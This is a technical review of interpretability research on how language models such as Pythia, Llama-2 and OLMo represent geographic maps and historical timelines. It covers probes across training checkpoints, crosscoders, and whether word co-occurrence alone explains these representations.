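The methods can be applied directly to maps and timelines. Both dating rules work on any score, including R². Concept Energy would also work, but with more noise, because these probes have few directions to average over. In Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues estimate the chance variation in OE at 0.21 for a probe with one direction and 0.05 for one with 15. The variation shrinks with the square root of the number of directions, so it would be about 0.15 for a latitude and longitude probe, which has two. A peak as high as the 0.38 for parts of speech would probably stand out from this variation, but a peak of 0.1 would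 not.

### From decodable to expressed

For subject-verb agreement, such as using "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", both studies measured the model's output as well as a probe. In Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues' probe for singular or plural rose most steeply at about step 297. The model's preference for grammatical sentences, measured on a benchmark of sentence pairs, rose most steeply at about step 1,414. In *Learning to Read Out*, probes on the final vector were 97% accurate in Pythia-1B and 93% accurate in Pythia-6.9B at step 512, while both models chose the correct verb of the two 50% of the time. By step 2,000, the probes and the models were all 100% accurate.

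The date of step 297 is somewhat uncertain because part of the early rise may reflect information about single words instead of agreement with a distant subject. A baseline that uses only the last word before the verb reaches 84.7% on Wang and colleagues' data, and their probe reaches 93% only after about 1,000 steps.

Some of the delay in behaviour occurs because the readout is also still being learned. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B's vector for the example above gives "is" the higher score with that checkpoint's readout, but "are" with the readout from the end of training. To test whether the readout's learning speed affects the delay, *Learning to Read Out* trained models of 31 million weights that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The task was to tell how common the next token is. The gap between probe and output closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate,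 but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. Final losses were within 0.06 of each other. The evidence is limited to one run per setting, but it suggests that a behavioural date depends partly on an optimiser setting unrelated to the information itself.

A probe can still be more accurate than the model's output when training ends. In "The author that admires the senators likes", a clause separates the subject from its verb. On sentences of this type, the probe is fully accurate at the end of Pythia-6.9B's training, while the model chooses the right verb 75% of the time. A rule that required 90% correct output would give no formation date.

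The fully trained Pythia-6.9B correctly picks the greater of two numbers 63% of the time, and a probe on its vectors is again fully accurate. But here a probe on the untrained model already scored 86%, probably because it could learn a value for each number from the token itself. An event name that contains the year, such as "2004 Indian Ocean earthquake", could raise an untrained model's score in the same way.

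### Dating without labels

For all of the dates so far, a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions, called features, and approximates each vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it. If they fit a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, the lists do not correspond, so matching a feature to its earlier versions is error-prone.

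A crosscoder avoids the need to match features between checkpoints by fitting one list of features to all checkpoints together. For a given input, each feature has one strength shared by all checkpoints, but a separate direction vector for each checkpoint. If that vector is close to zero in length at step 512 and long at step 4,000, the feature formed in between. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) fitted crosscoders to vectors sampled from 800 million tokens of text. *Learning to Read Out* adapts their design to the rows of the readout and fits it across 32 checkpoints.

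In that study's main dictionary for Pythia-160M, about 43% of the features are strong early and then decay, 50% emerge late and 7% persist throughout. In Pythia-6.9B, 98% persist. These shares depend heavily on the analysis settings. In one series of fits to Pythia-160M, a stronger penalty on using many features reduced the early-decaying share from 43% to 7%. In Pythia-1B, leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced the early-decaying share from 24% to 0.02%. OLMo-2-7B also has few early-decaying features, but this may be due to missing checkpoints rather than the model, since its public checkpoints begin at step 150.

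The period in which the features change most as a group varies much less between dictionaries. In 20 of 21 dictionaries for three sizes of Pythia, it runs from step 512 to about step 1,600, and in the other it starts at step 1,000. A crosscoder can apparently date a general reorganisation more reliably than the formation of a particular feature.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, fitted crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints. One triplet for Pythia-1B covers 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens (roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 136,000). Early features tend to respond to particular tokens, such as the "-ans" in "vans", and later ones to whole classes, such as nouns formed from verbs. This change continues after task accuracy levels off, so a plateau in accuracy does not mean that the representation has settled. The three checkpoints give only rough dates because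 the third comes after about 70 times as many tokens as the second.

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, ran about 26,000 exam questions through 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and kept the vector at each question's last token. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the vectors from the final checkpoint and applied it unchanged to the earlier ones. A language model named the features, and Sawmya and colleagues kept those whose names predicted well which questions would activate them.

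Fewer than 3% of these features were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000, fell by 32 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and rose by 56 points in the next 10,000 steps. It exceeded 99% at the end. Features related to history, biology, chemistry and business were inactive until about step 10,000, while some related to physics and mathematics were active from the first steps.

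These figures are weak evidence about when knowledge forms. The autoencoder captures only the directions the model uses at the end of training. If the model already represented chemistry at step 5,000 but along a different direction, the chemistry features would not activate. Training a new probe at each checkpoint avoids this problem, which may partly explain why WordNet categories were decodable by step 1,000 in a much smaller model. The autoencoder also activates exactly one feature per question, so a low share means that thousands of different questions activate the same few features. Physics features activate before the model has learned any physics, so an active feature does not necessarily indicate knowledge.

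None of the subject features that Sawmya and colleagues list refers to a location, a period or the state of an object. The features are topics, such as "Newton's Laws Applications" and "Land and Property Rights". Only three matched history: "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". This may be partly because the vector comes from the last token of a long multiple-choice question, where even a model with a good map of the world would have little need to represent the coordinates of a city mentioned earlier.

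## Maps and timelines in the finished models

Gurnee and Tegmark developed the measurement for maps and timelines but applied it only to finished models. A study of how these representations form would repeat it at each checkpoint. Six of their nine models are from Pythia, so their results show roughly what maps and timelines Pythia models have at the end of training, but not how those developed.

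### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places and three lists of people, works and headlines, each entry with a date. The world list comes from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and includes cities, lakes and buildings. They dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, because a model was unlikely to know them. Because they used the English Wikipedia, the list overrepresents English-speaking countries, and it includes many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country.

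They fitted a separate ridge probe at every layer of Pythia-160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and of Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B. The table gives R² on held-out names for two of the Llama-2 models, at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

| List | Names | Probe predicts | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
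| US places | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, 1950 to 2020 | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines, 2010 to 2020 | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

In both families, R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. The New York list had the lowest scores, probably because it is mostly obscure places such as the Borden Avenue Bridge. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made little difference. For world places in the 70B model, for example, R² rose from 0.911 to 0.926.

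Putting a question such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name also had little effect on the score, but putting ten random tokens there lowered it. A checkpoint study could therefore use the names alone, so that its results don't depend on whether early checkpoints can process a question.

The timelines are less precise than their R² suggests. Gurnee and Tegmark kept at most 350 people per decade, so their 37,539 historical figures must cover at least 107 decades. Even if those decades were consecutive, the years of death would have a standard deviation of about 310 years. The probe's root-mean-square error is the standard deviation times √(1 − R²), which is at least 125 years for the 70B model. A probe with errors this large can place people in roughly the right period but can't put contemporaries in order.

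This may explain an apparent conflict with *Concept Incongruence* (2025), which concludes that Llama "lacks a reliable representation of death year". Its probes test whether a person was alive or dead in particular years, all within 30 years of the death. A representation accurate only to the century would fail that test. Training the probes on only 233 people may also have contributed to the failure.

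### Pythia's lower scores

The Pythia models scored well below the Llama-2 models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. They reported their remaining results for Llama-2 only.

The two families differ in training text, tokenizer and optimiser settings as well as in number of training tokens, so they can't be treated as two points on one training curve. Even if the number of tokens explained the whole gap between them, comparing the finished models would not show when the map formed. Llama-2-7B might have come close to its final R² by 100 billion tokens, or it might have kept improving until the end. Meta released only the finished Llama-2 models, so outside researchers can't check.

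*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* finds that BERT-Large, with 336 million weights, is about as accurate as Pythia-1B. BERT trained on only about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, repeated many times during training. Text that states where places are may matter more than the amount of text. But BERT also processes text in both directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text.

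All Pythia sizes were trained on the same text, so the larger models' higher R² cannot come from extra data. The higher R² also does not show that they formed a map earlier, because a large model could start forming its map at the same step as a smaller one, or later, and still end with a better map.

### A map drawn from country labels

As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, country labels alone can be enough for a good map. Suppose that the model has one direction e_c for each country c, that these directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and that a city's vector contains nothing but its country's direction. The latitude probe can then use the weights

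w = Σ (mean latitude of country c) × e_c

Multiplying a city's vector by w gives the mean latitude of its country, because every other term is zero. For Lisbon (39° north), Porto (41°), Oslo (60°) and Tromsø (70°), the predictions would be 40, 40, 65 and 65. The squared errors sum to 52, and the squared differences between the actual latitudes and their overall mean sum to 677, so R² is 0.92. Yet Oslo and Tromsø have identical vectors in this model, even though they are 10 degrees apart.

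Leaving a whole country, such as France, out when fitting the probe tests whether a model represents more than country labels. If the model had only labels, none of the remaining places would have any component along the direction for France, so the probe would give that direction no weight. It would then predict the same location for every French town, somewhere near the middle of the other countries.

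Gurnee and Tegmark scored this test by proximity error. For each place, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. They preferred it to distance because an error of 500 kilometres matters more on the US East Coast than in Siberia. Random predictions would score 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the averages were:

| List | Block held out | Error with the ordinary split | Error with the block held out |
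|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Holding out entire countries more than doubles the error for world places, so part of the ordinary map's accuracy comes from fitting it to other places in the same country. The error is still far below 0.5, the score for random predictions, but a model with only country labels might also beat 0.5 by placing every missing country near the middle of the map.

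The probe's errors are better evidence against the label explanation. The probe tended to put a country left out of its training data in the correct direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. It could not do this consistently if each country had an unrelated label. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model represents relative positions and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

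The test does not rule out labels that cross national borders. If the vectors for French towns also encode "Mediterranean" or "Romance-speaking", a probe could place France near Spain and Italy without having been trained on any French towns. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such labels would fit their results. They conjecture that the model stores each place as a combination of nearby reference points, at several levels of detail. With enough overlapping labels, a set of labels differs from a map only in degree.

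Model size has little effect on the held-out error. For world places, the error is 0.170 in the 7B model, 0.156 in the 13B and 0.164 in the 70B, even though ordinary R² rises with size. A rise in R² during training could therefore reflect better recognition of individual places without any improvement in the arrangement of countries.

The objection is weaker for dates. Holding out a century barely changes the error for historical figures, probably because people who died in neighbouring centuries have similar vectors. The objection is strongest for New York City, where the 7B model's error is 0.473 with a borough held out, so the model may represent little about a place's location beyond its borough.

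Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether a probe was combining separate directions for different types of place, such as one for the latitude of cities and another for the latitude of lakes. When they held out all places of one type from training, the probe's error on world places in the 70B model rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. This suggests that different types of place largely share the same directions.

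### Country names in the Pile

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* repeated the world measurement on more model families and looked for the causes of errors in Pythia. It found that R² rises with model size within families and that even very small models produce a recognisable world map.

Larger models also have longer vectors, which could help the probe even if the vectors contain no more geographic information. The study tested this by joining each vector to a copy of itself, and scores fell slightly. But a copy adds no new directions, and for a ridge probe, duplicating the input is equivalent to halving the penalty λ, so the test does not rule out an advantage from longer vectors. Probing an untrained model of each size would be a better check.

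The study then counted country names in a sample of 3.5 million documents from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. It found 15 million matches, covering 98% of the countries on the list. Places in countries mentioned more often tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was mild and, in the smallest Pythia model, not statistically significant. Errors were also larger in the south, although this pattern was weaker in larger models. A place's population did not correlate with its error.

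These are counts of country names, so every place in Switzerland has the same count. The study didn't count the names of individual places because some are ambiguous. For example, the Swiss town of Fully would match every use of the English word "fully". The result therefore can't show whether a model locates a rarely mentioned town less accurately than a well-known one in the same country. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides evidence on the frequency of individual facts. It links the representation of relations such as country and capital to how often the two names occur together.

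Errors also became more unequal across countries as model size increased. The study measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country has the same error and approaches 1 when one country accounts for nearly all of the error. The coefficient can rise even when every country's error falls. If two hypothetical countries had errors of 400 and 200 in a small model and 200 and 50 in a large one, the coefficient would rise from 0.17 to 0.30. In the Pythia models, average error fell on every continent as size increased.

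If more mentions improve accuracy, the probe should become accurate earliest for the countries that the training text names most often. Researchers can't test this order using only the finished models, but they could compare the probe's error for each country at each checkpoint with the number of mentions up to that point.

### Whether the models use the map

In Llama-2-7B, Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose weights point in a similar direction to those of a space or time probe. When they set one of the space neurons to zero, the loss increased most on words about climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. Disabling another made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in". They also set a time neuron to a range of values, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

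Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the vectors for city names in GPT-Neo-1.3B, an earlier EleutherAI model also trained on the Pile. Edits that made a probe's predicted locations more accurate improved the model's prediction of the city's country, and edits that made them less accurate worsened it.

Location information in the vectors therefore affects the output, but country labels could produce the same result. If the model stored only country labels, moving Lisbon's predicted position closer to its true position would strengthen the label for Portugal, and the model would name the right country more often. The inputs also included each city's district, as in "London, Ontario", so some of the location information came from the text.

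### The current year in OLMo 2's checkpoints

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures which year OLMo 2's checkpoints treat as the present, not how they represent the dates of events. It uses prompts such as "In 1960 there" and compares the probability that the next word is "was" or "were" with the probability that it is "is", "are" or "will". It defines the model's current year as the first for which the past tense is less likely.

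In finished models, this year is usually close to the end of the training data. Pythia's data end in 2020, and the year is 2020 for Pythia-1B and 1.4B and 2019 for Pythia-6.9B. OLMo 2's data end in 2023, and the year is 2023 for the 1B model and 2024 for the 7B.

van Adrichem and colleagues also measured it at several OLMo 2 checkpoints. It stayed between 2020 and 2022 during the main pretraining stage and moved to 2023 or 2024 in mid-training. Either the new data or the falling learning rate could have caused the move. To find out what the data implied, the researchers counted how often each year appears with each tense in samples from the two stages. Exact matches to the prompt implied a current year of 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. The models shifted in the same direction as their training text, which makes the new data the more likely cause.

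The study does not report when the current year first becomes measurable. Its test also cannot be used to measure a timeline of events. In a version with 29 named events, such as "During the Brexit referendum campaign, there", the past tense was more likely for all of them, even the 2028 Olympics. The models either did not recall the dates or did not use them to choose the tense.

In the finished OLMo-2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a direction that the model uses to choose between tenses. Swapping the component along this direction between prompts with different years changed the predicted tense as expected, but the same procedure failed on an untrained copy of the model. In early layers, the direction also responds to the number 1789 in a sum, so it does not yet encode time there, only something about the number.

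### No map or timeline followed through training

Literature searches up to December 2026 found no study that applies a coordinate or event-date probe across the checkpoints of Pythia or OLMo, so neither family has a measured formation time for a map or timeline.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) applied other measurements to all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, so the number of checkpoints does not prevent probing for places and dates throughout training. Recent studies that probe for places and dates do not compare checkpoints. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares coordinate probes across layers. It splits the places at random, so it does not resolve the country-label objection. *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) predicts years of death from versions of a model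 called ChronoGPT whose training texts end in 2007, 2014 and 2024. Comparing these versions shows the effect of newer text rather than the effect of longer training, which a comparison of checkpoints would show.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fitted probes for six moral categories at 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, from step 0 to step 36,000. The angles between the six probe directions had largely settled by step 2,000, or 4.2 billion tokens, but probe accuracy kept improving until about step 25,000. A model's map of places might develop similarly, with countries settling into roughly the right arrangement long before a probe can locate individual towns. The study's first attempt did not fix the probe's random seed and produced false spikes at multiples of 5,000 steps, so researchers would need to refit their probes before reporting a sudden change in a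 map.

A researcher could test whether country labels form before a map by tracking the ordinary error and the held-out-country error separately. If the labels form first, the ordinary error should fall while the held-out error stays high until neighbouring countries begin to have similar vectors. If the two errors fall together, there is no sign that the labels form in a separate, earlier stage.

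A curve of readout accuracy over pretraining, whether for maps or timelines, would have to start from the untrained model. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) used a linear readout to predict the coordinates of street intersections from a model of routes through Manhattan. R² was 0.988 for the trained model and 0.534 for one with random weights, so dating the map to the first R² above 0.5 would place its formation before training began. An untrained model may score lower on place names in ordinary text.

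## Whether word co-occurrence explains the maps and timelines

A language model could form a map of places just by learning which words appear together. Lisbon and Porto both appear in texts about Portugal, often near the same words, and Oslo mostly appears near different ones. Any method that gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours will therefore put Lisbon closer to Porto than to Oslo. The same should hold for years, since a text that mentions 1942 is more likely to mention 1943 than 1850. If co-occurrence alone can produce the probe scores seen in finished models, those scores are not evidence that a transformer learns more than word associations.

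Researchers test this explanation with static word embeddings. Methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large corpus. "Paris" has the same vector in "Paris, France" and "Paris, Texas" because no network processes the name in context.

Liétard and colleagues made this comparison for 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They fitted the same probes to Word2Vec and five small language models, and measured how far each probe's average error fell below the error with shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, the reduction was 50% for Word2Vec, 56% for BERT-Large (the best of the language models) and 36% for GPT-2. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec did best, at 67%. All the average errors were in the thousands of kilometres.

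Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this weak result to the models' small size, since the largest had about 345 million weights. Word2Vec also had more training text, at least 100 billion words of news compared with about 3.3 billion words for BERT. The comparison shows that co-occurrence can produce a rough map, but it doesn't rule out that larger language models have better ones.

### From word counts to sine waves

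Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shape that such a map or timeline should have. They start from the probability Pᵢⱼ that words i and j appear near each other, within 16 words in their experiments. If the two words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ, the product of their separate frequencies. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* measures the departure from that:

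M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

An entry is 0 if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. It lies between −2 and 2 and is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ).

An eigenmode of this matrix is a pattern that assigns a number to every word and that the matrix merely rescales when it multiplies it. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ, and the modes with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the matrix. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that training Word2Vec approximately amounts to finding these leading modes. Word i's coordinate in dimension μ of the embedding is then

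Wᵢμ = Φᵢμ √|λμ|

where Φᵢμ is the number that mode μ assigns to word i. An embedding with 300 dimensions keeps the 300 strongest modes.

The central assumption is that co-occurrence within a set of words depends only on distance. For months, this means that January and March appear together as often as June and August, after allowing for how common each word is. Let C(Δ) be the matrix entry for two months separated by Δ, and let x be a month's position in the year. Multiplying the wave cos(kx) by the matrix gives

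Σ C(Δ) cos(k(x + Δ)) = cos(kx) × Σ C(Δ) cos(kΔ)

with both sums over all separations Δ. The sine terms cancel because C is the same forwards and backwards in time. The wave comes out with a different height but the same shape, so it is an eigenmode. The same holds for sin(kx), provided that the wave completes a whole number of cycles in the year.

In Wikipedia text, Karkada and colleagues find that month co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the gap, as exp(−|Δx|/σ). They let the year run from −1 to 1, so that the wave with n cycles has kₙ = πn. Its amplitude, up to a factor shared by all the waves, is

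aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²))

The formula is exact only for a large number of evenly spaced words. With σ = 0.5, for example, the association weakens by a factor of about 2.7 over three months.

| Cycles per year (n) | σ²kₙ² | Amplitude aₙ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 9.87 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 22.21 | 0.21 |

The slow waves have the largest amplitudes. The sine and cosine of the slowest wave place the months on a circle, with January opposite July. The next pair goes around its circle twice a year, so January and July land on the same point, but that circle's radius is only slightly more than half as large. A plot of the two strongest directions therefore shows the months in a circle in calendar order.

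Historical years don't wrap around, so their waves need not complete whole cycles. The slowest wave rises through the middle of the period, and a linear probe can add faster ones to straighten out the ends. For places, the waves run across a surface, and the strongest patterns change slowly from one side of the map to the other. Karkada and colleagues also derive a limit on the probe's squared error when it uses only the r strongest directions. For large r, the limit shrinks as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, so halving it takes twice as many directions in the first case and four times as many in the second.

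They checked these shapes against word vectors from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia and against the fully trained language model Gemma 2 2B. In both, the months formed a circle and the years formed the predicted kind of curve. In the word vectors, the curve had kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that co-occurrence no longer depends only on how far apart the years are.

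The evidence for maps is looser. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues worked by eye both to choose the prediction's two parameters and to compare the predicted and measured patterns. In Gemma 2 2B, they left out the strongest pattern because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

### The circle without month pairs

If the circle came only from sentences that mention two months, removing those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues simulated the removal by setting every month–month entry in the matrix to its chance value of zero. They then computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when finding the circle because the word is also a verb.)

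The circle remains because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". The month pairs are only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, and 1,000 dimensions are too few to reproduce every entry, so the vectors follow the broad seasonal pattern. The order of the months also reappeared in a much smaller matrix with only the months and ten highly seasonal words, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

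Karkada and colleagues expect the same for geography. If they are right, a test that filtered out every sentence naming two cities would probably leave a model's map intact, because words for food, weather, languages and institutions would still link neighbouring places. Counting how often two cities appear together would also miss much of the text that indicates they are close.

Co-occurrence can also produce nested groups. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies the same theory to words arranged in a taxonomy, where words co-occur less the farther apart they are along the branches. Nested labels for continents, countries and regions could form this way, so a map that comes from co-occurrence could consist of either positions or labels.

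### Static vectors on the published lists

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for world places and historical figures on static word vectors, representing each name by the average of its words' vectors. Depending on the embedding, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The same probes reached 0.74 and 0.70 on Pythia-2.8B, and 0.87 and 0.78 on Llama-2-7B.

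Averaging the vectors of the words in a name puts static vectors at a disadvantage, because the average for "John Adams" mixes the associations of every John and every Adams. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to that article. The table compares the methods on the names that have a Wikipedia2Vec article vector.

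| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
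| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. On year of death, they beat it and come close to Llama-2-7B. But they have an advantage, because each vector is already tied to one place or person, while a transformer has to work out from the name which one is meant. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, which is the source of the lists.

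Maps with equal R² can still differ in quality. Pythia and the article vectors have about the same R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. Pythia must therefore place most towns more accurately but make some very large errors, perhaps by confusing places with similar names.

The scores for averaged vectors may not be due to co-occurrence alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) predicted coordinates using only the sequences of two to four characters in each name. R² was 0.61 for world places, slightly higher than for averaged static vectors on the same list. Recurring words such as "County" help a probe whichever vectors represent them. Comparing trained static vectors with random ones assigned to the same words would measure the contribution of co-occurrence more fairly.

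Spelling does not account for the best transformer results. Garg finds that for world and US places, the Llama-2 probes explain 63 to 77% of the variance that spelling does not. But for New York City, spelling alone reaches an R² of 0.33, and Llama-2's scores of 0.22 (7B) and 0.36 (70B) are not clearly better.

### What the transformers add

Most of the transformers' advantage over word averages comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. A probe could score highly by identifying only the country. When Barenholtz predicted each place's coordinates from the average for its true country, R² was about 0.96, higher than for Llama-2-7B. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, 0.20 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.06 for GloVe.

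These correlations understate what the transformers encode. Only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, so a probe fitted to the whole world gains little accuracy from information about where a place lies within its country. Barenholtz removed everything in the vectors that a country label could predict and fitted a new probe to the remainder. In Pythia-2.8B, the correlations within countries rose to 0.47 for latitude and 0.49 for longitude.

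He then removed what the static word vectors could predict beyond country, which lowered the two figures only to 0.37 and 0.34. This is the best evidence in his study that Pythia encodes more than country labels and the fixed associations of the words in a name. It doesn't rule out richer associations, such as those in the article vectors, which he did not remove in this test.

When whole continents were held out, every method predicted the missing coordinates worse than a constant guess at their average would have. This is a harsher test than Gurnee and Tegmark's held-out countries, because the probe has to extend the map far beyond the places it was fitted to. With whole periods held out, R² was 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, but below zero for the static vectors. The transformers' timelines therefore generalise a little better than those of the static vectors, though still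 poorly.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar limit in commercial text-embedding models. These models process a text as a whole, so they are not a static control. The method subtracts the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones, or the vectors of southern places from those of northern ones, and ranks the remaining texts or places along the resulting direction. With two pairs of places, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.62 for latitude and 0.80 for longitude.

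For newspaper articles from 2020 to 2025, the method could order days between the dates used to define the direction, but could not reliably order days outside that range. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the direction follows changes in what the news is about rather than an abstract time axis. Gradual changes in vocabulary would produce the same pattern, so the result fits the co-occurrence account but does not test it directly.

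Transformers, unlike static word vectors, can also use context to correct a misleading association. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the word "May" alone, the word's vector stayed out of place on the circle of months in every layer. When "May" followed the words "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer.

### When a map from co-occurrence should form

The co-occurrence account implies when the maps and timelines should form during training. This timing is a prediction, because the derivation concerns word embeddings and the comparisons with language models used fully trained ones.

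If word co-occurrence explains the maps, a rough map should form early. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learn correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex ones. Their word vectors needed only 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, and Pythia has trained on about that many tokens by step 1,300. The comparison is loose because the Pile is not all encyclopedia text, and because the word vectors are calculated exactly from the full co-occurrence counts, while Pythia learns by small updates.

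Coarse distinctions should also form before fine ones. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* analyses the kind of matrix factorisation that approximates Word2Vec. This 2025 paper shows that, from small starting weights, training learns the strongest components first. In the simplest case, a component's current strength s approaches its final strength λ according to

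ds/dt = 2s(λ − s)

so that it reaches half of λ at time

t = ln(λ/s₀ − 1) / (2λ)

where s₀ is its strength at the start. In the month example, the final strengths are the squared amplitudes, 0.288, 0.092 and 0.043. If all three waves start at 0.001, they are half formed at times 9.8, 24.5 and 43.4, in arbitrary units. The wave with two cycles takes 2.5 times as long as the slowest, and the wave with three cycles takes 4.4 times as long. On a map, the division between east and west should therefore appear well before the order of towns within a country. The real gaps could be smaller, since Pythia and OLMo use optimisers that enlarge the updates to weights with small gradients.

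Finally, if co-occurrence explains the maps, a rough map should need few layers. Barenholtz reports that in the fully trained Pythia-2.8B, the input vector of a name's last token, before any layer has processed it, gives an R² of 0.50 for latitude and 0.57 for longitude. The best layer reaches 0.76 and 0.79. But 97% of the names span several tokens, which the layers have to combine. Single-token places should therefore become decodable first, in the input vectors, and longer names should follow in later layers. Tokens that recur across names may account for part of the input score, so this test needs the untrained model as a baseline.

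Two findings would count against the co-occurrence account: the arrangement of towns within countries emerging as early as that of continents, or the middle layers having a map of single-token places while the input vectors still predicted location no better than those of an untrained model. Confirming the account's predictions would be weaker evidence, because other accounts also predict that coarse structure emerges before fine structure. For example, a model that stored separate facts about each place might learn countries first because their names are more common.

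Because Pythia's data order is published, researchers could test this more directly. For each checkpoint, they could compute static word vectors from exactly the text the model had seen by then, and fit the same probe to those vectors and to the model's activations. If probe performance rose together for both at first and later became higher for the transformer, the checkpoint where they diverged would show when the transformer began to add something beyond fixed word associations.

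No checkpoint data yet test this timetable for maps or timelines, and the nearest evidence concerns other structures. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) tested nine checkpoints of the first-generation OLMo-7B with a probe that decodes whether and how items are related. Scores rose gradually and had largely not levelled off by the last checkpoint. If maps developed in the same way, much of their improvement would come late, but relations between items may depend on more than pairs of words. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found three phases in how the vectors of Pythia and OLMo-2 spread out during training. Its measures use no coordinates or dates, so they cannot show when a map forms.

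### A learned association can still be a map

Even if co-occurrence fully explains where a map comes from, the model may still use the map in its computation. Karkada and colleagues make this point about their own result, and cite work in which language models use circular representations to calculate, for example, which month is five months after November. Llama-2's time neuron also affects which decade the model predicts, whether or not the timeline came from word statistics.

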